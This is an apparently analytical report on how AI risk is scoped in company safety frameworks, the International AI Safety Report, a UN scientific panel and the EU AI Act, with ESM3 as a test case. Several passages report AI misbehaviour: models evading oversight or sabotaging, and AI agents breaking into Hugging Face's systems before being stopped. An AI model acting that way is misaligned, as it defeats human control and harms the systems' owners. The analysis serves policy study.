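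Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it tests only for automated AI research. It says AI research suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess, and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers quickly. The second reason is a good one for testing AI research first, but those tests would not help if a model became very good at designing weapons while remaining mediocre at improving AI.

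In April 2026, Google DeepMind tried to catch some risks earlier by adding lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. That level doesn't compare the model with people. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

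### Other developers and widespread use

These thresholds bind only the companies that adopt them. A group could use a model from a developer with no such policy, or download a model's weights and remove the safeguards. It could also use a specialised biological model, which a framework for frontier AI may not cover.

How strict the companies are willing to be depends partly on what their competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore promises to delay its own work only in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence of a significant lead in developing models that can automate AI research. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to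 judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, and says that some of its precautions will achieve little unless the whole industry takes them.

The reasoning is sound for any single decision, because withholding a skill that everyone can already get elsewhere protects few people. But if every company follows it, standards could slide towards those of the least careful. A capability threshold can't prevent that, because it only marks the point at which a model is dangerous, and how companies respond depends on competition.

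Harm from widespread use fits these policies even less well. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice to a hundred million people, or employers gradually hand over hiring to similar models that share a bias. No single skill reaches a threshold in either case, and OpenAI's fifth condition excludes damage that builds up slowly while people could still repair it. The companies say that other teams and rules deal with such problems. OpenAI adds that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention.

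One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets, but only "moderate capacity" for acting independently and deceiving people. If such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely, the developer should make a strong argument that it won't. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where models help to train and test their successors, and later in governments. A model that is below the threshold in a customer-service department could be above it in a defence ministry.

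## The International AI Safety Report and its focus on the most capable general-purpose systems

AI companies compare their models with novices, experts or their own staff, whereas the governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 compared AI systems with one another. Their declaration drew attention to the "frontier" of AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best that existed at the time. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of that summit, has the same focus. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to its advisory panel. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

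### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, quotes the declaration's definition of the frontier. The definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The signatories agreed to a broader definition than the one the UK government used as the summit's host, which had no clause on narrow AI.

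The clause on narrow AI is ambiguous. The words about matching today's most advanced models come after it, so they may apply to narrow systems too. If they do, a program that designs proteins would qualify only if people compared it with the best systems in its own field, since it can't match a leading chatbot at law or poetry. If they apply only to general-purpose models, any narrow system that could cause harm might qualify, as long as someone considered it "relevant".

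The word "today's" is also ambiguous, since it could mean 2023 or whenever someone applies the definition. Under the first reading, the scope grows every year as more models pass a fixed mark. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and around 95% by 2026. A model that scored 40% now would be in scope on that test under the first reading but far out of scope under the second. The second reading better fits the ordinary meaning of a frontier, and it is the one that matters for the Safety Report.

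Neither reading requires anyone to decide which people a machine should match, but neither refers to a level of danger. Some system is always the most advanced, so a frontier definition always covers at least one, even if it is harmless, whereas a human-level definition may cover none for decades.

### What the second edition left out

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It acknowledges that this scope is narrower than that of the first edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

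Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for focusing on the most capable general-purpose systems. The first is what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect, so governments risk either adopting measures that don't work or acting too late. Bengio and colleagues think this dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, and want to concentrate their analysis there. The second reason is that they want to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, such as those by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

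A focus on subjects with thin evidence doesn't explain the new scope very well. The Safety Report no longer covers environmental effects, although the UN panel lists them among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, partly because nobody measures them in a standard way. Some of this harm also comes directly from work at the frontier, because training ever larger models adds to the demand for energy. The second edition still covers harms from AI-generated media, although it describes the evidence for these as robust. Dividing the work between two bodies is a better justification, but it depends on the UN panel covering what the Safety Report no longer does.

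### What the UN panel covers

The Safety Report assigned the panel this role before its members' term had begun. Fattahi (2026), in an analysis also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dates the report's release to 3 February. The General Assembly had created the panel the previous August, but according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members began their three-year term on 12 February. They produce annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, which inform governments without recommending policies. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, which should make it easier to coordinate the panel's work with the Safety Report.

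In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that covers three of the four missing subjects at some length. On bias, it discusses discrimination against women, children and racial minorities, and how poorly AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages. On privacy, it warns of surveillance of whole populations. On the environment, it covers energy, water, greenhouse gases, minerals and electronic waste, and the panel plans a separate brief. Copyright gets much less attention. The panel asks how copyright rules can adapt to AI, but copyright is not among the seven domains listed on its *Preliminary Report* page or the briefs it has said it plans.

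General-purpose AI is also the panel's main topic, and the panel does not aim to cover every risk. It presents specialised systems mostly as beneficial, such as for disease screening or crop-failure warnings, and considers them easier to govern in high-stakes fields. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a later brief by the panel, also mentions the benefits of specialised systems in health and agriculture. A dangerous specialised system could therefore get little attention from either body. The panel's founding resolution also excludes military uses of AI, and the Safety Report has no section on autonomous weapons.

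The panel's first thematic brief, announced in September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about loss of control, which the Safety Report had already covered. It examines how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The panel's definition is looser, requiring only that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident comes closer to the panel's definition, since OpenAI did eventually stop the agents.

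When he announced the brief, Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. Only the second condition concerns the system's capabilities. The panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, which comparing models would not reveal.

### Eight risks and a loosely applied rule

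The second edition has three chapters. The first explains how general-purpose AI works, what it can do now and how it might change by 2030. The second covers the eight risks in the table below. The third covers managing risk, including company practices, technical safeguards, models whose weights anyone can download, and society's ability to recover from harm. The table's last column is a rough judgement of whether a model must be near the frontier to cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues don't sort the risks this way.

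| Group | Risk | Examples in the second edition | Does it take a model near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent | No |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Text that changes beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments | Often not |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | An agent that found 77% of the flaws in real software in a competition | For the most advanced attacks |
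| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Expert-level laboratory instructions | Partly |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | Invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice | No |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | AI that operates outside anyone's control | Probably |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets | Falling demand for junior workers in some jobs, such as writing | Partly |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI, reliance on AI companions | No |

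"Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread use across society. The EU AI Act instead uses the word for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and determines which models pose that risk partly by comparing them with the most advanced ones.

Reliability failures don't fit the idea of a frontier risk well. A model invents a court case because it lacks an ability, and weaker models generally make more such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues can still argue that part of the problem is new, because an agent that acts by itself may do damage before anyone can intervene. This argument covers an agent that deletes a company's files, but not a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose.

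Dependence on AI tools has even less to do with how capable the most advanced models are. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. An app can have this effect with a model that is years out of date, if it flatters its users and keeps them talking. The risk depends more on how many people use the app and what behavior its designers reward than on how well the model scores on a science test.

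Bengio and colleagues interpret "general-purpose" broadly, which brings specialised biological tools into scope. They include AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and other models that predict the structures of varied biological molecules, because people can adapt them to several tasks. A model trained to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact or where a drug might bind. The Levels of AGI scale, by contrast, lists AlphaFold as a narrow system. The broad interpretation affects what readers learn, since the second edition includes findings on the potential misuse of biological tools, according to Fattahi.

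Including the biological tools is sensible, but the same reasoning would make most large scientific models general-purpose, since a weather model can also forecast floods, crop yields and wind power. The Bletchley clause on narrow AI would have covered the biological tools without broadening the meaning of "general-purpose".

### Models that fall behind the frontier

If a report defines its scope by comparison with the best existing models, a model can fall out of scope as the best ones improve, even if it hasn't changed. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index. The best score on that index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards, according to figures that the UN panel reproduces. If a report covered every model within 10 points of the best, a new leading model would stay in scope for about 15 months at the earlier rate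 and about eight months at the later one.

When AI progresses faster, researchers have less time to study each model while it is in scope. Gathering evidence about effects on people still takes as long as before, so a strict frontier rule could make the evidence dilemma worse. For example, researchers might need two years to learn how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers, and by then the model would be out of scope.

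Some models become more dangerous after newer ones overtake them, because more people can get the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that once developers release a model's weights, they can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. They also describe distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to fine-tune a highly capable one. A group with little money may then acquire an ability that only a few companies had a year or two earlier.

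Newer models are now more capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards against biological misuse. But a downloadable model with the same knowledge and no safeguards would be more dangerous than Opus 4 was. The companies' fixed baselines handle this case better than a focus on the most capable systems, because the standard for judging a model's help stays the same when newer models are released.

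Falling behind can make a model less dangerous in some fields, though. In cybersecurity, defenders can use better models to fix the flaws that older ones could exploit. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. An older model that could attack only through those flaws would now be less useful to a criminal, at least against people who had installed the updates. Biology is different because the human immune system can't be updated as quickly as software.

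A type of harm can also stop requiring the most capable systems. Making a convincing fake photograph once required advanced AI, but people now do it with cheap apps. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. A rule that strictly limited the scope to frontier systems would have excluded this harm just as it became common. Bengio and colleagues rightly include it, but this shows how loosely they apply the rule.

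### What the narrower focus gains

It still makes sense for a scientific report to concentrate on the most capable models, because new abilities usually appear in them first. Studying them gives some warning of what cheaper models will do later. Experts also have limited time, and many other researchers already work on bias and privacy. The second edition includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which help governments prepare for abilities that don't exist yet.

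A moving scope also does less damage in a report than in a law. If the Safety Report stops covering a model, governments may give that model less attention, but nobody loses a legal protection. A law that applied only to models near the frontier could end a developer's duties because a competitor had released a better model. Legislators who adopt the report's focus would need to add a rule that keeps those duties in force.

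When contributors discussed the second edition in February, Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, called for attention to job anxiety, manipulation, loss of autonomy and damage to social cohesion, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Nelson was not objecting to the narrower scope, and the second edition has sections on most of these subjects. At the same event, Bengio said that because current models are so uneven, people should assess their risks one capability at a time. This approach is closer to the companies' lists of dangerous skills than to using a single frontier.

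Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that bias and privacy matter too. They note that the Bletchley Declaration recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, and they leave these to assessments such as the UN panel's. This answer is reasonable for the subjects the panel has taken up. It is weaker for copyright, and it doesn't cover harmful specialised systems that neither body studies closely.

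Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. He approves of one passage in the panel's preliminary report, which traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. His criticism also applies to frontier comparisons, because ranking models by capability leaves out these decisions.

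The panel accepts much of this when it discusses testing, saying that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. It gives an example from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a message about intravenous insecticides. A model could have the best scores in the world on English benchmarks and still make that mistake in a clinic.

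## The EU AI Act and the protein model ESM3

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, some of a developer's legal duties depend on how its model compares with the most advanced models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of specialised models don't have these duties, even if their models could help someone make a biological weapon. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a useful test case because lawyers and researchers disagree about whether it is specialised.

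### How the Act defines systemic risk

The definition combines three terms, each with its own article:

1. A *general-purpose AI model* "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for use in many other products (Article 3(63)).
2. *High-impact capabilities* are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)).
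3. A *systemic risk* is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that use them (Article 3(65)).

Under this definition, a specialised model that could help start a pandemic poses no systemic risk, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

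The AI Act's *Article 51* applies only to general-purpose models. It classes a model as posing systemic risk if the model has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII. According to the AI Act's *Recital 111*, one of the notes that explain the law's purpose, these criteria include the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, and the tools the model can use.

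The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 200 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it. They may learn this before training starts.

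A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that a model's safeguards make it safe enough to avoid classification. This is sensible, because the duties include maintaining those safeguards.

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve, but the 10^25 compute threshold stays the same until the Commission formally changes it. A model could therefore pass the threshold and still be far behind the most capable models. If a developer argues that this is true of its model, the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification, so a competitor's later release wouldn't automatically end the developer's duties.

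### Measuring high-impact capabilities with benchmarks

Article 51 also allows for benchmarks, which measure capability more directly than training compute does. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggested a method to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. This outside study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

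They start with a table of test scores for more than 30 models. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. Their worked example uses four tests, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

S = 2.6M + 3.27G + 2.3L + 1.98H − 5.25

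S is the model's overall score. The other letters stand for four tests: M for MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), G for GPQA-diamond (science), L for MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and H for HumanEval (programming). A regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. A model that got 75%, 55%, 60% and 90% on the four tests would score 1.66 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

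To save money, the proposed tests would run in stages and stop if a model did badly. A model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be out of scope immediately. This can contradict the formula. A model with 60% on MMLU-Pro and full marks on the other three tests would score 3.86, nearly four times the threshold, but a regulator who followed the stages would never calculate that score. The percentages are illustrative, but any minimum for a single test could exclude a model with uneven capabilities.

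The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. GPT-4o is now so far behind the best models that many cheap models would exceed a threshold based on it, while a threshold based on one of the best current models would cover only a few. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and thresholds every six months, and accept that some models would no longer be covered.

Developers might also make a model do badly on the tests on purpose to avoid the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let a substantially higher result from the regulator replace the developer's. They expect developers to worry about their reputations too, since customers read the same scores.

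None of these tests could detect a dangerous protein model. ESM3 can't read the questions, so it would fail at the first stage. If someone ran the other tests and recorded zeros, ESM3 would score −5.25, the lowest possible result. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would not assess biological capabilities effectively. Their method is a reasonable way to find the most advanced language models, which is most of what Article 3(64) requires.

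### What ESM3 does

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and their shapes largely determine what they do. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe how they trained ESM3 on the sequences, structures and functions of billions of proteins. They converted all three kinds of information into tokens, hid some of the tokens at random and trained the model to fill them in. The training minimises this quantity:

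L = −E[(1/|m|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₋ₘ)]

x is the full set of tokens for a protein, m is the hidden set, and x₋ₘ is what remains visible. The sum runs over the hidden tokens, and E is an average over many proteins and choices of what to hide. The model does better when it gives the correct hidden tokens a higher probability. Developers train some language models in much the same way, with words instead of pieces of protein.

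A user gives ESM3 part of a protein, or some desired features, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes and colleagues used it to design a glowing protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known one. They estimate that natural glowing proteins this different are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the developers offer the other two only through an online service with safety filters. Hayes and colleagues report that they used 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train the largest.

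The most detailed legal analysis of ESM3, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), mistakenly gives this figure for the smallest model instead. The mistake affects its argument. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters if the amount of data stays the same. Trained on as much data as the largest model, the smallest would have needed about 1.5 × 10^22 operations and the middle one about 7.6 × 10^22. Both are below the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models.

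### Taking ESM3 through the test

Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3 with the Act's definitions and then with the Commission's guidelines. The table follows the same steps but lists the largest model and the downloadable one separately.

| Question | Largest ESM3 | Downloadable ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers build it into other products? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have at least a billion parameters and self-supervised training on a lot of data? | Yes | Yes |
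| Did training take more than 10^23 operations? | Yes | Probably not |
| Can it generate language, or make images or video from text? | Not human language | Not human language |
| Can it perform a wide range of distinct tasks? | Disputed | Disputed |
| Did training take more than 10^25 operations? | No | No |
| Could the Commission designate it as a systemic risk? | Only if it is general-purpose | Only if it is general-purpose |

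ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given shape, label functions and improve a design in repeated steps. These are distinct tasks, but they all concern proteins. The Act doesn't define "significant generality" or specify whether a model can be general within one field, so it doesn't settle the dispute about tasks.

The Act's recitals offer support both for and against counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which means the correct answers come from the data itself. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and it learned by filling in hidden tokens, which is a form of self-supervision. But Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example and mentions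 text, audio, images and video, but not proteins. Since a typical example doesn't exclude other kinds, Recital 98 seems to be better evidence about ESM3, at least if read literally.

Qureshi and colleagues also take two passages as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. Recital 110 refers to biological risks and to lower barriers to developing weapons, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. These passages are weaker evidence that legislators meant to include purely biological models, because the annex would also make sense for a chatbot that can read DNA.

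The Commission's guidelines give less support for including ESM3. Their main criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or produce images or video from text. The largest ESM3 model used more than ten times that much compute. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it fails the generation requirement, because the Commission's references to text and speech suggest human language. The downloadable version probably fails both requirements.

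Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that the Commission could interpret "language" more broadly. Protein sequences have an alphabet of amino acids whose order carries meaning, and the Commission never specifies that the language must be human. It also counts computer code as text, which slightly supports the argument. But people write code to tell machines and other programmers what to do, and nobody uses proteins to communicate that way. A court might accept the broader meaning, but a developer reading the guidelines probably wouldn't expect it.

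Hopkins's other suggestion is more convincing. The Commission allows for exceptions, so a model that doesn't meet the criterion is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission repeats in its *General FAQ* that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". The exception has no minimum for training compute, so it could also apply to the downloadable model. Whether ESM3 qualifies then depends on the same undefined words in Article 3(63).

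Qureshi and colleagues cite the Commission's examples of models out of scope as further obstacles to covering ESM3. These include models of "physical systems" and one that generates songs with lyrics. They argue that if a model with a little human language doesn't qualify, a model with none plainly can't. This doesn't follow, because the Commission excludes the song model for its narrow set of tasks, not for having too little language. The same condition applies to models of physical systems. The examples therefore don't settle whether ESM3's tasks are narrow.

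Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, it would not automatically be classed as posing systemic risk. Its largest version used about a ninth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it. Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could do so, because ESM3 was state of the art in protein design and, in their judgement, could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. But Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 can't match those models at most tasks, so the Commission would probably have a stronger case if it relied on ESM3's impact.

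ESM3 appears to fall outside the systemic-risk rules for now. The Act's definition is ambiguous enough that it could include ESM3, but the guidelines exclude it by default.

### Why the Commission chose language

The Commission says it uses a simple criterion because general-purpose models have too many uses for a precise list of required tasks to be workable, and because many developers need an easy way to check whether the law applies to them. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

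The language requirement partly makes up for that imperfection by excluding huge but narrow models such as weather forecasters. The Commission reasons that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It also includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce many kinds of visual content, though it considers them usually narrower than language models.

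This is a good reason to treat language models as general. It also suits the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as giving technical information to companies that build products with it. A company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's chatbot needs to know what the chatbot can and can't do.

A narrow range of abilities is a poor reason for excluding a model from the systemic-risk rules. The breadth of a model's abilities affects how many industries depend on it, but a biological attack could require help with only one field. Breadth therefore works fairly well as a criterion for information duties, but for systemic risk it is under-inclusive, in Schuett's terms, because it leaves out dangerous specialised models. The problem comes partly from the Act itself, which makes general-purpose status a condition for both sets of duties.

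### Four remedies and their costs

Qureshi and colleagues propose four ways to bring ESM3 and similar models under effective rules. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret Article 3(63) broadly enough to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, then designate it under Article 51. This needs no new law, but a court could reject the interpretation. The developers could also ask for a reassessment after six months if they had new reasons. Hopkins would prefer general guidance on biological models, because case-by-case decisions might treat similar models differently and overlook those that nobody brought to the Commission's attention.

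The Commission could also revise its guidelines by dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or adding a test for generality within a specialised field. It can do this alone, but the guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act. If the Commission dropped the language requirement completely, developers of weather or chess models large enough to meet the compute criterion would have to show that their models were narrow.

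If the Commission dropped the requirement but kept the 10^23 threshold, the downloadable ESM3 would still fall below the threshold, although the exception for unusually general models might cover it. A test for generality within biology would suit that model better. But classifying a model as general-purpose imposes only the basic duties, some of which don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. The Commission would still have to designate ESM3 before its developers had to assess the risk of biological misuse. Revised guidelines would therefore do little for biosecurity without the first remedy, and Qureshi and colleagues recommend using the two together.

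A more reliable solution is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. This would end the argument about whether proteins are a language. It would take time, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. They amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, two months after Qureshi and colleagues presented their paper. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent website about the Act, lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 51, Annex XIII, or the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk.

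The fourth remedy is to use other laws. The EU could add biological models to its export controls, which cover some biotechnology but not the weights of these models. This might slow the models' spread to other countries, but it wouldn't stop someone inside the EU from misusing one. A proposed European Biotech Act could require risk assessments for biological tools, but Qureshi and colleagues consider such plans too new to judge.

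Critics may object that more regulation would slow useful research. Hopkins answers that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts scientific research. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Hopkins thinks the largest ESM3 model falls outside this exemption because it has commercial uses. A free model for academics might be more likely to qualify, which could weaken all the remedies that rely on the Act.

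None of these remedies would undo the release of the smallest ESM3, since people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies. They would be more effective for future models, because developers could test those models and decide what to release before anyone had a copy.

### Classifying systems by their use

The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of what its provider intends it to do, regardless of how it compares with the best models or with people. The category includes AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It also includes AI intended for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control.

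These rules cover weak and narrow systems that a capability threshold would miss. A simple program that ranks job applicants might be useless for anything else and worse at judging people than an ordinary recruiter. That weakness makes it more likely to reject good candidates. The same duties apply however well the program performs, because the rules are based on its use.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, describes the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on applying the rules. Under the draft, a tool is high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores to filter candidates. A program that checks a job advert for discriminatory wording isn't high-risk. A program that writes a job description from requirements chosen by a person could also be exempt, but one that chooses the requirements would be high-risk.

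The same draft deals with chatbots and other systems with many uses. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, the answer depends largely on how the provider describes the system. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This prevents providers from avoiding the rules through vague marketing, but it may also encourage them to formally exclude uses that they expect customers to try.

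Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make a broader case for regulating uses and effects. One general-purpose model can help with hiring, legal drafting and children's stories, which have different risks. Rules for the model as a whole tend to rely on what its uses have in common, such as the model's size and training compute. Those are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of the harm in a particular use. Wang and colleagues would use such technical measures sparingly and look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including points outside the AI system where someone could stop it.

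For biological misuse, this approach could mean checking orders at companies that make DNA, whichever model a customer had used. Such checks have a clear advantage over the 10^23 threshold because a criminal could switch to a smaller model but would still need the DNA. The approach works less well if the only practical safeguard is to withhold a dangerous model, because regulators can't watch every private use once people have downloaded it. Duties that apply before release are therefore still useful, even if compute is a poor way to decide who has them.

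### What the high-risk rules miss

The high-risk rules don't cover most biological misuse because they are based on the provider's intended purpose. ESM3's developers intend it for protein research, not weapons, and Annex III doesn't list protein design. A diagnostic device containing ESM3 might be high-risk as a medical product, but the duties would apply to the device and wouldn't stop someone from using a separate copy of the model at home.

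The rules also miss harmful uses that aren't on the list. The list covers uses such as selecting workers, controlling borders and running power stations, but not a companion app that makes lonely people more isolated. The app's provider may have to tell users they are talking to an AI, but that duty is much lighter than those for high-risk systems.

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. A program that only follows fixed rules written by people may be too simple to qualify, even if it controls something dangerous. The high-risk rules therefore apply only above a minimum level of technical sophistication, though that level is far below human ability.

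The 2026 amendment widened some of these gaps, at least temporarily. It postponed the duties for uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Mayer Brown says the rules will apply to systems in service before the new dates only if their designs change significantly, though the position for public authorities is less clear. An employer could therefore keep using an old, inaccurate hiring program after the rules take effect.

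Legislators also narrowed the term "safety component". AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The earlier rule was too broad, because a program that adjusts the colour of a car's dashboard lights shouldn't face the same duties as one that controls the brakes. The condition about failure matters because software meant only to improve performance can still cause an accident.

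The same amendment includes a different kind of rule that might suit biological models better. From 2 December 2026, it bans providers from selling AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A provider can't avoid the ban by stating a different purpose, and the ban applies whether or not the model is general-purpose or near the frontier.

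A similar rule could require reasonable safeguards for any model that could foreseeably help people make dangerous pathogens. It would avoid the dispute about language and the need to compare ESM3 with chatbots. But it would be harder to enforce than the ban on images, because a person can usually recognise a sexual image, while even an expert may be unable to tell from a sequence whether a newly designed protein is harmful. Regulators would need a way to identify dangerous biological outputs without asking developers to make and test them.

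## How much risk specialised biological models add

The case for extending the EU's rules to ESM3 depends on the assumption that such models would noticeably increase the danger of a biological attack. Researchers disagree about whether they would. The question also matters outside Europe, because biological models are a common example of what a human-level definition of AI risk leaves out.

These models belong to a larger group called biological tools, which developers train on biological data. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into or design new proteins with a chosen property. Others estimate how a mutation would change a virus. Medical researchers use them to find drugs and design vaccines.

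### Skills that no person has

Biological tools are hard to compare with people. Nobody can work out a protein's shape unaided from a list of several hundred amino acids, so there are no human scores to rank a tool against. The Levels of AGI scale puts AlphaFold in its top category, but a harmless tool would also belong there if it did something no person can do. A protein model like AlphaFold would score close to zero on the ten general abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure, because it can't answer a question in words. Neither result indicates how much the tool would help an attacker.

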